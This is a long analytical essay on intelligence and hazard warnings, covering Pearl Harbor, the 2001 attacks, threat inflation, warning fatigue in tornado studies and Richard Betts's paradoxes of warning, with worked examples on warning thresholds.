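In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision*, RAND Corporation researcher Roberta Wohlstetter explained why the attack came as a surprise without attributing it to negligence. RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019) summarizes her explanation as a failure to see the signals, meaning evidence that pointed to the coming attack, amid the noise, meaning everything else that arrived with it. The diplomatic intercepts, radio bearings and consular reports lay in different offices, and no single person or agency put them together. Officials gave most attention to reports that fitted their expectation of an attack in Southeast Asia.

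The political scientist Erik Dahl disputes Wohlstetter's account. He argues that the analysts' main problem was too little relevant information, particularly about the time and place of the attack, rather than too much irrelevant material. In *From Pearl Harbor to the Paris Attacks*, a student essay on surprise attacks, Moretti compares the two views and suggests that deception by the attacker causes both problems. Japan guarded its plan so closely that even extensive codebreaking did not reveal it.

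Either view weakens the case for punishment. If the signals were missing or hard to separate from the noise, the officers could not reliably tell real threats from false alarms, and threatening their careers would not have helped them do so. Under Wohlstetter's account, defensive warning can even make real signals harder to find, because officials who forward every doubtful report to protect themselves add to the noise.

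Copple is harder on Kimmel and Short. She argues that the warnings were ample and that the two men kept waiting for something to remove their remaining doubt. She recommends that military planners stop relying on unambiguous warning and act on ambiguous signs. This would lower the threshold for action, but her evidence comes from two successful surprise attacks, Pearl Harbor and the Arab attack on Israel in 1973, so it cannot show how many false alarms would result. The congressional committee, which studied only one case, also a failure, conceded that the crucial items seemed more important in hindsight than they had at the time, but still held that the commanders had enough information to judge correctly.

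### The attacks of 11 September 2001

Al-Qaeda's attacks on New York and Washington are the other standard American case of a missed warning, though analysts had warned of the general danger. Moretti, drawing on the political scientists Daniel Byman and Richard Betts, writes that George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, had warned forcefully about al-Qaeda, but that the agencies lacked specifics about the attack. The CIA and FBI might have found more leads if they had shared information better. Leaders had also received so many warnings of possible terrorism that they had become less sensitive to them.

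Byman thought policymakers had made worse errors of judgment than analysts. Betts argued that when leaders have ample but imperfect warning and decline to pay for costly defences, they are at least as responsible for the failure as the agencies. The earlier warnings had not prevented the attacks, but they gave scholars reason to shift some of the blame away from the people who had issued them. An analyst might reasonably conclude that warning too often is safer than warning too little.

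Few analysts were sanctioned afterwards. Together with the treatment of intelligence officers after Pearl Harbor, this counts against the simple premise that missing an attack ends an analyst's career. A weaker version could still be true, because a small chance of public disgrace may frighten people more than a large chance of a bad performance review. Analysts may also overestimate the chance of disgrace, since Kimmel is much better remembered than the officers who kept their jobs. But this version needs direct evidence that analysts are afraid, which a list of disasters followed by inquiries does not provide.

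Official language about threats became more alarming after 2001. The 2002 National Strategy for Homeland Security said that terrorists could strike "any time, any place with virtually any weapon". Defence policy reviews dwelt on uncertainty and listed many dangers without estimating how likely each was. These documents came from political leaders and planners, who mostly decide policy, so the documents are poor evidence of what analysts privately believed. But they are central to an influential argument that the United States exaggerates threats for reasons other than blame.

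### The case that inflation dominates

In *The Terrible Ifs* (2008), the political scientist Benjamin Friedman argued that American security policy follows a version of the precautionary principle, the idea that a government should act against a possible harm even if the evidence is uncertain and the cost of prevention is high. He thought officials justified enormous spending by pointing to what could happen and ignoring what was likely to happen.

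Friedman's clearest example is the "one percent doctrine" that the journalist Ron Suskind attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney. It held that if there was even a 1% chance of terrorists getting a weapon of mass destruction, the United States had to act as though it were certain. Friedman compares this to insurance. A 1% chance of losing $10,000 justifies paying up to $100 to prevent the loss, while a certain loss justifies paying almost the full $10,000.

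He does not object to guarding against unlikely catastrophes. Under the threshold rule, a government that thinks a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm should take precautions once the probability reaches 1%. The doctrine goes further by treating that 1% as 100%, which is inflation in the strict sense and removes any limit on how much the precautions may cost.

Friedman attributes alarm about national security to the interests that benefit from it. In a dispute over pollution, environmental groups stress the danger and businesses stress the cost of regulation, so the public hears both sides. In national security, he argues, almost every organised interest gains from a sense of danger, so no one warns the public about exaggerated threats. Threats justify military budgets and arms contracts. Members of Congress protect defence jobs in their districts, think tanks depend on grants from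 the bureaucracy they study, and both political parties think vigilance wins votes.

Friedman thinks rival services rarely expose each other's exaggerations, because each has received about the same share of the defence budget every year since the Kennedy administration. The army gains little by casting doubt on the navy's account of China if that won't win it a larger share, and both gain if the total grows. Threats can be exaggerated without anyone lying, because people whose job is to watch for one kind of danger describe that danger, and hardly anyone has the job of asking whether the money would save more lives elsewhere.

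Blame plays almost no part in Friedman's argument. He expects agencies to exaggerate a threat when their budgets depend on it, whether or not anyone has recently been punished for missing one, and he expects neglect where no such agency exists. His example is terrorism in the 1990s, which had no large agency pressing the issue and arguably got too little attention. He also suggests that the lack of a big military establishment helps explain America's slow response to Nazi Germany. If fear of blame were the main cause, an embarrassing surprise should matter more than whether an agency already had a budget to defend.

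The essay argues from examples and does not try to measure how often threats were inflated or deflated. Its conclusion also depends on Friedman's own estimates of the dangers, some of which now look too low. He wrote that Russia no longer had significant expansionary aims and that North Korea's nuclear programme was due to be shut down. Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and North Korea went on testing nuclear weapons. His estimates may still have been reasonable in 2008, but these events show how hard it is to call a warning inflated without an agreed measure of the threat.

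His criticism also covers the whole security establishment, including politicians, contractors and the press, rather than official assessors alone. He treats intelligence agencies partly as a remedy and suggests giving them more power at the expense of the military services, because intelligence can show how large a danger is. An agency can have the same stake in danger as the rest of the establishment and still employ analysts who lose little if a particular threat turns out to be small.

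### A lean toward "true" without any blame

Officials may overestimate some things even when nobody will punish them. Jeffrey Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, reports on 63,130 judgments by 1,894 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They were military officers and civilians attending four colleges in North America and Europe. Each official read 30 to 40 statements about world affairs and estimated the chance that each one was true. The only consequence was individual feedback on how well they had done.

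The officials were badly overconfident. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time. About two-thirds of them would have scored better by answering 50% to every question, and 96% would have scored better by making every judgment less certain. Members of the public who took one of the surveys online showed much the same pattern, so the officials did not learn their overconfidence from inquiries into intelligence failures.

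The officials also leaned toward believing whatever statement they were given. To test this, Friedman wrote 280 questions in two opposite versions and assigned the versions at random. For example, some officials estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. Since the two statements rule each other out, the average answers should add up to 100%. They added up to 110%, and the total was above 100% for 244 of the 280 questions. Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how something could be true than how it could be false, or that they tend to agree with what they are asked to consider.

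This gives Jeffrey Friedman a possible explanation of threat inflation that doesn't depend on Benjamin Friedman's argument about budgets or on fear of blame. An analyst asked to judge whether a country is building a bomb will find that hypothesis a little too plausible just because it is the one being assessed. Jeffrey Friedman thinks this may have contributed to the mistaken American judgment in 2002 that Iraq wanted aluminium tubes for a nuclear programme, and he recommends that analysts weigh several explanations together.

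But a false positive in his study is a false statement that an official thought likely to be true, which need not be a false alarm. For one question, officials estimated the chance that Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022, and those who leaned toward "true" were too hopeful. Leaning toward "true" produces alarm only when the statement describes a danger. Warning services ask many questions of that kind, but the survey did not test whether officials overestimate danger specifically.

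The lean is also small. A total of 110% means each version received about five percentage points too much. If the two versions are equally likely, officials give each about 55%, which multiplies the true odds by 1.2. The same factor would raise an estimate of 5% to about 6%. Under the squared-error formula, a superior who penalised low forecasts five times as heavily as high ones would raise the same 5% to about 21%. The survey result can therefore account for a slight lean, but a much larger one would need another cause.

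Overconfidence was the larger error. Statements that officials gave a 10% chance of being true turned out to be true 32% of the time. If officials misjudged warnings of attack in the same way, they would dismiss many real dangers as unlikely. They may not, because true statements were common in the survey while real attacks are rare, so someone who rates most attacks as unlikely will usually be right.

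Real assessments, where analysts do have reputations to protect, sometimes show the opposite pattern. Friedman's article describes a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes of 1,514 forecasts from the Middle East division of Canada's intelligence secretariat. The forecasts were underconfident, meaning that events the analysts called likely happened more often than they estimated, and events they called unlikely happened less often. Some scholars attribute such caution to professional cultures that discourage analysts from taking risks. Friedman also cites two smaller American studies, one of which found overconfidence that diminished over time, while the other found a mixture of errors.

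One would expect the Canadian pattern from analysts who fear being clearly wrong in either direction. A cautious analyst might report a 5% danger as 15% and a 90% danger as 75%. An analyst who feared only misses would overstate both dangers. Researchers who study only improbable threats cannot distinguish caution from fear of a miss, because both motives produce reports that are too high.

Blame therefore explains less than the story of disaster and inquiry suggests. A small, steady lean toward whichever hypothesis an analyst is examining can arise without it, and so can exaggeration that tracks an agency's budget year after year. Blame should produce a shift toward alarm soon after someone is removed from their post, and the shift should be larger in directors than in the analysts who draft assessments. Jeffrey Friedman could not look for such a shift because each official took the survey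 only once and risked nothing by answering wrongly.

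## False alarms, warning fatigue and the push toward silence

False alarms can make official assessors warn less often for two reasons. First, an assessor whose alarm proves false may lose standing with superiors and withhold the next warning about an uncertain threat to protect their career. Second, the people who receive warnings may respond less after earlier ones proved false, or seemed to, which is called warning fatigue. An assessor who expects this may keep quiet about an uncertain threat so that people will believe a later warning about a more certain one.

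Warning fatigue harms the public, so it counts as part of the harm a false alarm does. Only an assessor's fear for their career is a blame asymmetry. In the earlier example, a miss did 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, and the best threshold for warning was 5%. If each false alarm also weakens later warnings, and this does as much harm as the false alarm does directly, the total harm doubles from 1 to 2 and the best threshold rises to 2 / (2 + 19), or 9.5%. Even an assessor with no career to protect should then warn less often, and how much less depends on how strong the fatigue is.

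### Reluctance inside a warning staff

In *Warning Intelligence* (1987), Cynthia Grabo gave an insider's account of the reluctance to warn. She spent 30 years as a strategic warning analyst for the US Department of Defense. For 25 of them she was a senior researcher and writer for the Watch Committee, an interagency group that began meeting weekly after North Korea attacked South Korea in 1950.

Warning analysts must reach a judgment long before all the evidence is in, but Grabo thought they naturally tended to wait for more. She attributed this only partly to fear of being wrong. Analysts with rigorous academic training could find it harder to commit to a judgment because they knew how weak their evidence was. Those who had already published a view were reluctant to change it. Analysts who disagreed with recognised experts and their own superiors felt pressure to conform, even in agencies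 that officially welcomed dissent. These tendencies all favour the agency's existing view, which in most weeks is that no attack is coming.

Grabo argued that analysts should not avoid the difficulty by always reporting the worst case, because a warning staff that did so would lose all credibility. But she wanted them to report possible disasters even when these were unlikely, and to say that they were unlikely. She thought that a warning in early December 1941 of even a 10% chance of an attack on Pearl Harbor would probably have led the navy to disperse the fleet.

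Her later book, *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), opens with an anecdote from a meeting of intelligence officials. Someone recalled that analysts who used her method had correctly forecast both the North Korean attack and China's entry into the war. A newcomer replied, "you couldn't have done a very good job, because no one believed you". Analysts who expect blame when consumers ignore their warnings gain little from being right early.

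Grabo was defending her own profession, and in 1987 she wrote that the North Korean attack had caught the intelligence agencies largely by surprise. Both accounts can be true if a few specialists saw the attack coming but their agencies did not. She doesn't say how often analysts held back a warning, so her testimony shows only that the reluctance existed.

### How a consumer stops acting

The example of 1,000 cases, 50 of them real dangers, also shows how false alarms can lead a sensible consumer to ignore every warning. Suppose the consumer hears only that the assessor has raised the alarm, not how likely the danger is, and thinks ignoring a real danger is nine times as bad as responding to a false alarm. By the threshold rule, the consumer should respond if at least 10% of warnings prove true.

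| Assessor's threshold | Dangers caught (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) | Share of warnings that prove true | Chance that ten warnings in a row are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19 | 35 | 36% | 1% |
| 5% | 39 | 215 | 15% | 19% |
| 2.2% | 45 | 408 | 10% | 35% |
| 1% | 48 | 608 | 7% | 46% |

As the assessor lowers the threshold, the added warnings rest on weaker evidence and fewer of them are true. At a threshold of 2.2%, only 10% of all warnings are true, and below that this consumer does better to ignore every warning. An assessor with a 1% threshold would warn of 48 real dangers, but the consumer would act on none of the warnings. If a miss counts as 19 and a false alarm as 1, the public's loss would be 950, compared with 638 if the consumer still responded and 431 at the 5% threshold. An assessor who warns too readily for fear of misses can therefore cause more misses than one who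 warns too seldom.

This breakdown occurs only if the consumer weighs missed dangers against false alarms differently from the public, and the assessor withholds the probabilities. A consumer who shared the public's ratio of 19 to 1 would respond to any set of warnings of which more than 5% proved true, including the 1% assessor's. If the assessor stated the probabilities, the consumer could choose to respond only when the probability exceeded 10%, and would then act on 30 of the 50 real dangers and 101 of the harmless cases.

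Real consumers have to learn the true share from experience. Even at the 5% threshold, which serves the public best, any ten consecutive warnings have a 19% chance of all being false. A minister who judges by the last ten may stop trusting an assessor who has done nothing wrong.

### False alarms that were not false

Warnings of attack are especially prone to looking like false alarms because plans change. Troop deployments are the easiest preparations to see, but an army may complete them well before its supplies are ready. Leaders may then postpone an attack because of bad weather, late units or a last attempt at negotiation. Grabo pointed out that better intelligence collection and analysis produce earlier warnings, which leave more time for a postponement to discredit them.

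Her main example is Hitler's attack on Western Europe, which he postponed repeatedly in the early months of the war, often at the last minute. Some of the warnings came from the deputy to Admiral Canaris, the head of German military intelligence, who was passing information to the Dutch military attaché in Berlin. His warnings were correct when he gave them, but each time the attack was postponed. The French and Dutch came to disbelieve such reports and failed to alert their forces for the attack of 10 May 1940. An agency that counted a warning as false whenever troops didn't cross the border on the stated day would have lowered its rating of one of its best-placed sources.

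An attacker can also create false alarms on purpose. According to Copple, Egypt held a yearly exercise near the Suez Canal from the late 1960s that simulated an invasion of Israeli-held territory, in order to accustom Israeli intelligence to an annual surge of troops. About a week before the real attack in October 1973, Egypt announced that it was calling up four divisions of reservists for the exercise. It then announced publicly that it had released 20,000 of the reservists.

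Israel had expected 48 hours of clear warning, enough time to call up its reserves and move them to the border. Its senior commanders did not realise until 5 October that Egypt was not holding another exercise, and by then more Egyptian infantry and munitions were already on their way to the canal. Israel ordered a partial call-up on the morning of 6 October, the day of the attack and at least two days later than its plans required.

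Besides growing used to the exercises, Israeli intelligence relied on assumptions known as "the Concept", which held that Egypt would not go to war without long-range strike aircraft and enough Scud missiles to deter a counterattack deep inside Egypt. Major General Eli Zeira, the director of military intelligence, expected any war to begin with a bombing campaign and watched Egypt's airfields for it, but Egypt planned to cross the canal with ground forces. An analyst who believed the Concept would have dismissed the build-up even if Egypt had never held an exercise. The case shows assessors growing used to alarming evidence, but not suspecting an attack and keeping quiet for fear of being wrong.

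### Measuring fatigue with tornado warnings

Tornado warnings allow better tests than these stories because forecasters issue many of them and someone checks whether a tornado followed. About three-quarters of the US National Weather Service's tornado warnings are false alarms. Researchers call this share the false alarm ratio, which is different from the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm.

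For many years, studies of hurricanes, floods and other hazards mostly found no warning fatigue. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) reported a large effect from false alarms. The two economists compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, using a regression to control for other influences on casualties, such as the tornado's strength and the length of advance warning. When the local false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. The ranges reflect different definitions of the local area and the period for counting false alarms.

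The result held across those definitions, so it is less likely to be a statistical accident. But Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning. Places with many false alarms may also have weaker houses, or tornadoes that are harder to see coming, and a regression can adjust only for measured differences.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned households in counties that had just had a tornado or a tornado warning between 2008 and 2010, and asked people what they had done. They completed 804 interviews covering 17 events, finishing within about a month of each event so that memories were fresh. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken any protective action. Based on the published coefficient, the odds of acting were about 18% lower with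 ten extra percentage points of false alarms, and the odds of taking shelter, as opposed to doing nothing, were about 39% lower.

Trainor and colleagues believed this was the first direct quantitative evidence that false alarms reduce protective behaviour, but they urged significant caution in interpreting it. Their response rate was only 11%, and their sample overrepresented women, white people and people over 65. Everyone in a county also has the same false alarm ratio, so the 804 interviews include at most 17 different ratios, and a few unusual counties could produce the result. One of the 17 events was a Bronx tornado that forecasters had missed, so people there had no timely warning to respond to.

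The interviews also left it unclear how false alarms could cause fatigue. Nearly two-thirds of respondents rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 ("all the time"), though most of the areas had false alarm ratios above 50%. In the regressions, the actual ratio did not predict what people believed about false alarms, and their beliefs did not predict what they did. Most respondents had noticed very little, unlike the villagers in the fable, who stay home because they have noticed that the boy keeps lying. Experience may shape habits that people can't put into words, or the counties may have differed in some other way.

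In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) repeated the test with more people and got a different result. In the summer of 2016 they ran four online surveys of 4,162 adults in 12 southeastern states, where most American tornado deaths occur. On average, respondents guessed that 39% of local tornado warnings were false. The true average for their counties over the previous five years was about 87%, and some 30% of respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning had been false. Respondents' guesses were again unrelated to the actual false alarm ratios in their counties.

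This time, whether people said they had responded to a warning was not predicted by the actual ratio or by the number of warnings their county had received. The published figures also limit how large an effect the surveys could have missed. At the 95% confidence level, they imply that ten extra points of false alarms lowered the odds of acting by at most about 3% in one pair of surveys and 6% in the other, far below the 18% that Trainor and colleagues estimated.

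Lim and colleagues also found that people who believed false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to act. Each additional percentage point in the perceived false alarm rate was associated with just under 1% higher odds of acting. People who thought warnings were more accurate were also more likely to act. The two beliefs were almost unrelated, which suggests that respondents did not treat a false alarm as evidence of a bad forecast. When a warning proved false, they reported much more relief and gratitude than during the warning, and no more anger.

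These surveys also have weaknesses. The respondents came from a commercial panel and described tornado warnings that some had received long before. Nearly all lived where false alarms were very common. If fatigue sets in once half of warnings are false and then levels off, comparing counties where 80% of warnings are false with counties where all of them are would miss it.

Experiments avoid the problem of differences between places. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, gave participants a series of overnight temperature forecasts with advice from a decision aid, and after each one they chose whether to salt a town's roads. The journal's press release, carried by InsuranceNewsNet as *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, reports a significant, moderate cry-wolf effect among 354 participants.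 Yet lowering the false alarm ratio did not significantly improve compliance, according to the summary in Lim and colleagues. Giving people the probability of freezing did improve trust and compliance, which fits the example of the consumer who ignores bare alarms but can still use stated probabilities. However, the participants' choices put no lives at risk, and they heard no sirens.

The experiment is the best evidence that warning fatigue exists. The evidence on its size in real emergencies conflicts. The larger survey, which can rule out all but a small effect, deserves more weight than the one that compared 17 counties, but the death rates Simmons and Sutter reported are still hard to dismiss. Fatigue is probably real but modest, at least for warnings that ask people to take shelter for a short time. An effect of that size would raise the best warning threshold a little, but it would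 not justify withholding a warning that the evidence clearly supports.

### When forecasters raised their threshold

The National Weather Service tracks misses and false alarms and uses them to evaluate forecasters and their offices. Research that Lim and colleagues cite found that the false alarm ratio fell after 2012, as the service put more emphasis on reducing it. Forecasters also warned of a smaller proportion of tornadoes in advance and gave less notice.

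An expert interviewed for The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* said that "our skill hasn't changed" and that forecasters were using "a higher threshold for warning". Signal detection theory predicts that, when skill stays the same, a higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but more missed tornadoes. This is also a documented case of performance measures pushing a public warning service toward silence, without anyone having to lose a job.

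It is harder to say whether the forecasters began issuing too few warnings. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit because tornadoes tend to kill more people where the false-alarm ratio is high. But he and Sutter had estimated in 2009 that false alarms and the length of notice had about equal effects on casualties. They concluded that the service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to give longer notice, or by shortening notice to reduce false alarms. On that estimate, the higher threshold should have left the number of deaths about the same.

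The forecasters' shift may still have been worthwhile, because warnings take up people's time. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, and values that time at $2.7 billion. If deaths don't change, fewer hours under warning are a gain. So although the shift is good evidence that assessors respond to how their superiors score them, it is weak evidence that the response harmed the public.

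Fear of warning fatigue can also keep agencies quiet even when no one scores their warnings. In *'Deaf Ears'*, a conference paper on floods and bushfires, Mackie (2016) suggests that emergency agencies may play down a danger or delay a warning because they worry that the public will tire of the message. If fatigue is as modest as the tornado surveys suggest, agencies that do this give up useful warnings to prevent a smaller problem.

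### The case that deflation dominates

Benjamin Friedman thought that American officials exaggerate threats because almost every organised interest gains from a sense of danger. A former Defense Intelligence Agency officer, writing in the national security publication The Cipher Brief, describes opposite incentives. When a policymaker acts on a warning that proves false, everyone knows who gave the order, and the policymaker loses political capital, damages relationships or gets a reputation for raising false alarms. But blame for failing to act on a true warning also falls on colleagues, predecessors and the institution, so waiting is the safest course for a policymaker's career.

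The same logic can apply to the person who writes the warning, because a false alarm is easier to trace to one analyst than a miss. The harm from a false alarm also begins as soon as the government responds. Grabo notes that mobilisation is expensive, disrupts the economy, frightens the public and could even provoke an enemy who had not yet decided to attack. A leader who mobilised for nothing knows which agency to blame. Dangers are also rare, so an assessor who stays silent is usually right. On this view, a warning service would normally play down threats and turn to alarm only briefly, after a disaster.

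The former officer's main example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. American intelligence identified the likely invasion and its timing, the CIA director took the warning to Moscow in person, and the government released secret information at an unusual pace. But governments imposed the most important sanctions and greatly increased their supply of lethal weapons to Ukraine only after the invasion began. The article finds the same pattern in the attacks of 11 September 2001, Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014, the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the fall of the Afghan government in 2021 and the Hamas attack of 2023.

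The Ukraine case supports the claim about policymakers but is evidence against extending it to assessors. The analysts gave a firm, public warning even though policymakers were slow to act. If the policymakers' caution had spread to them, they would probably have hedged. The list of cases includes only dangers that were real, a fault Chan also saw in studies of surprise. It leaves out warnings that leaders were right to ignore, so it cannot show that leaders respond too little overall. People who fail to act also do not always share the blame. Kimmel lost his command within ten days of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

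Some cases from volcanology do not fit the claim that a false alarm is always the more dangerous error for a career. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, a paper on when to issue eruption alerts, contrasts an evacuation at the Caribbean volcano La Soufrière in 1976–77 with three failures to warn. The eruption that officials feared at La Soufrière did not come, but later reviewers judged the evacuation justified. The failures to warn at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia in 1985, Ontake in Japan in 2014 and Whakaari in New Zealand in 2019 drew lasting criticism. Four crises are a small sample, and the paper mentions them only in passing. They also concern how people judged officials afterwards, and the officials may have feared something different at the time.

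The deflation argument is strongest for a junior analyst in a large agency during a quiet period. It is weaker for the head of a small service with sole responsibility for one danger, because responsibility for a missed warning is easy to assign. When a volcano erupts without warning, for example, people know which service was supposed to monitor it and who runs that service.

### False alarms or warnings without instructions

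People may also ignore warnings because they don't know how to respond. Trainor and colleagues found that households without an emergency plan had less than half the odds of taking protective action compared with households that had one. In their model, the false alarm rate would have to rise by about 38 percentage points to reduce the odds as much. Households that make plans are probably more cautious already, so the plan itself may explain only part of the difference.

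Lim and colleagues asked people who had not responded to a warning why they hadn't, and let them choose several reasons. Only 459 said they did not believe the alert was accurate, while 1,341 said they did not believe the storm was a threat, and 868 said they thought they were not in danger because of a previous experience. The last group may include people who had grown tired of false alarms. The most common answer suggests a different problem, since people can believe that a tornado is nearby without seeing why it matters to their own house.

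Tornado warnings give unusually clear instructions. Each one names an area and a period and advises people what to do, usually to take shelter where they are. This advice may be one reason the tornado studies found so little fatigue even when warnings were unreliable. Intelligence warnings often lack such advice. The many warnings of terrorism before September 2001, for example, gave few specifics.

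The division of labour between assessors and consumers makes this hard to fix, because assessors who recommended a response to every threat would gain a stake in seeing their advice followed. The former intelligence officer proposes giving a named person on the consumer's side the job of turning warnings into action, and having leaders rehearse their responses before a crisis. He now runs intelligence for a large company, and he says its managers moved staff out of danger before the invasion of Ukraine because they took his team's warning seriously. This is his own account of his success, and relocating employees is much easier than getting an alliance to act.

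The wording of a warning also matters. The eruption paper argues that compliance falls most when people read alerts as yes-or-no predictions that keep failing, and recommends presenting them as signs of raised risk, as fire-danger ratings do. LeClerc and Joslyn's result is consistent with this advice. A forecast of a 20% chance has not failed when nothing happens, so the consumer has less reason to stop listening and the assessor has less reason to fear having written it. But a minister cannot tell from a percentage alone what to do, and none of these studies compared equally unreliable warnings with and without instructions.

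## Betts's paradoxes of warning

Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, has argued since the 1970s that no improvement in procedure can completely free an agency from pressure both to warn more and to warn less. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), an article he wrote after the Vietnam War and congressional inquiries into the intelligence agencies, he described many sources of error as "unresolvable paradoxes and dilemmas". He developed the argument in the book *Surprise Attack* (1982), the article *Warning Dilemmas* (1983) and the book *Enemies of Intelligence* (2007). If assessors became much better at telling real dangers from harmless cases, some of his paradoxes would shrink, but others would remain.

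### More sensitivity, less attention

A more sensitive warning system catches a few more attacks but raises many more false alarms. Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, repeats Betts's conclusion that these false alarms then reduce sensitivity. Making the people who watch for danger more alert therefore makes the people who must act on it less alert.

The premise about false alarms holds even for very skilled assessors. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) note that it is common for most warnings from automatic detectors to be false, even when the detectors are very sensitive and have very strict thresholds. Suppose a very skilled agency catches 99% of attacks and raises an alarm in only 1% of harmless cases. If one case in 1,000 is a real attack, the agency would still raise about ten false alarms for every attack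 it caught.

The strength of the paradox depends on how much less leaders listen, which is an empirical question. It holds in full only if they stop listening altogether. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, lowering the warning threshold from 5% to 1% raised the number of dangers caught from 39 to 48. Lost attention would cancel that gain only if the share of warnings that people act on fell by about a fifth, for instance from 50% to 40%. The larger of the two estimates from the tornado surveys implies a fall from 50% to about 46%. If ministers respond to warnings as householders do, a more sensitive system still leads them to act on more dangers, though it also produces many more wasted responses.

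One of Betts's examples comes close to that. In May 1973 the Israeli command thought an attack more likely than it did in October, but none came. Betts learned from the scholar Michael Handel that Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility because he had been wrong in May. Elazar complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers, and in October, when he was right, he failed to sway his colleagues. He kept his post, but the false alarm reduced his influence over the next decision. The story rests on one private communication, and Israel's intelligence chiefs also had a theory that implied Egypt would not attack.

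### Warnings that prevent the danger

A self-negating warning prompts action that prevents the danger, so the warning looks false. Betts took the idea from Avi Shlaim's study of the 1973 war. If analysts predict an attack and the enemy cancels it because surprise is lost, the analysts' success makes the prediction untrue and discredits them. In a review of *Surprise Attack*, Meneses Ciuffardi points out that nobody can therefore prove from events that a warning worked, although everyone can see a failure.

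| | The leader mobilises | The leader does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **The enemy planned to attack** | Usually no attack | Usually an attack |
| **The enemy had no such plan** | No attack | No attack |

Suppose troops are gathering on a border. One analyst thinks there is a 60% chance that the neighbouring country has planned an attack, and another puts it at 10%. The leader mobilises the army, and no attack comes that month. If mobilisation would deter nine out of ten planned attacks, a quiet month was 90% likely if an attack was planned and certain if none was. By Bayes's rule, each analyst should multiply the odds of a planned attack by 0.9. This lowers the first analyst's estimate to 57% and the second's to 9%, so they disagree almost as much as before, even though both have updated correctly.

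If the leader had done nothing, the same quiet month would have been much better evidence. If nine out of ten planners would have gone ahead, each analyst should multiply their odds that an attack was planned by 0.1, which lowers the first analyst's probability from 60% to 13% and the second's from 10% to 1%. So the record can show who was right, but mainly when leaders ignore the warning.

The effect also distorts an agency's statistics. If an agency issues 20 warnings, eight of them about real plans, and its government deters six of those plans, its records will show two attacks and 18 apparent false alarms. That is a false alarm ratio of 90%, although only 12 warnings, or 60%, were mistaken. Superiors who judge analysts by these records will punish some of them for warnings that helped prevent an attack.

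Even an assessor who could perfectly distinguish real threats from false ones would appear to have raised only false alarms if every warning deterred an attack. Superiors cannot solve this problem by forgiving every warning that led to a response, because an analyst who was simply wrong can also claim to have prevented an attack.

Other evidence can sometimes show whether a warning was correct when given. Historians know that many of the warnings the Dutch received in the winter of 1939–40 were correct, because they know that Hitler repeatedly postponed the attack. Police who break up a terrorist plot may find explosives and bring the plotters to trial. Warnings can't prevent some dangers, such as tornadoes, so weather forecasters' false alarm ratios aren't distorted in the way an intelligence agency's are.

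The same difficulty weakens a common defence of intelligence agencies. War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, introduced an interview with Betts by saying that successes such as thwarted attacks far outnumber failures but attract less attention. That may well be true of terrorist plots, where arrests can be counted, but nobody has a reliable count of wars that never began.

### Normal and exceptional theory

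Betts illustrated his 1978 article with a story about a researcher who served in the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Every year, worried colleagues came to him with predictions of war. "I denied it each time," he reputedly said. "I was only wrong twice." If they asked him once a year, he was right 46 times out of 48, but his two errors were the world wars.

The subtitle of *Warning Dilemmas* contrasts "normal theory" with "exceptional theory". A normal theory predicts that events will follow their usual pattern, and an exceptional theory predicts that this time they will not. Experts usually predict better than other people because they know the usual pattern best and it usually holds. But a surprise attack breaks the pattern, and experts can give many good reasons why it should not happen. In *Enemies of Intelligence*, as the Federation of American Scientists quotes it, Betts concluded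 that "in unusual situations the nonexpert may do better". An agency can't identify those situations beforehand, so it doesn't know when to prefer the nonexpert's judgment.

Part of this paradox is only a difference in thresholds for warning. A colleague who predicted war in all 48 years would have been right about both world wars and wrong 46 times. That person would have done better than the expert in the exceptional years without any ability to recognise them. To show that the nonexpert was better at telling exceptional years from ordinary ones, one would also have to count the nonexpert's warnings in the ordinary years.

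Knowledge can also damage discrimination when a whole profession shares a false assumption, as American specialists did about Iraq in 1990 and Israeli intelligence did about Egypt in 1973. Someone who had never learned the prevailing theory could have given the troop movements more weight. Testing assumptions should reduce this part of the problem, though experts can't test all of them, and most are presumably right.

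Betts proposed a modest remedy in *Enemies of Intelligence*. According to Dujmovic's (2007) review in the CIA's journal, the book recommends having a generalist known for "exceptional thinking" argue in every major estimate that events may break from the pattern. The experts would still make the main judgment. The generalist would need protection in any agency that promoted people on their yearly accuracy.

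### Why the cures bring new errors

Betts thought that the usual remedies for intelligence failure were either impractical, because leaders lack the time for them, or helpful in some ways and harmful in others. The simplest is worst-case analysis, which treats every threat as serious and so, in effect, lowers the warning threshold almost to zero. According to an essay on the website E-International Relations, Betts objected that this is expensive and that leaders become less sensitive to real threats if all threats count equally.

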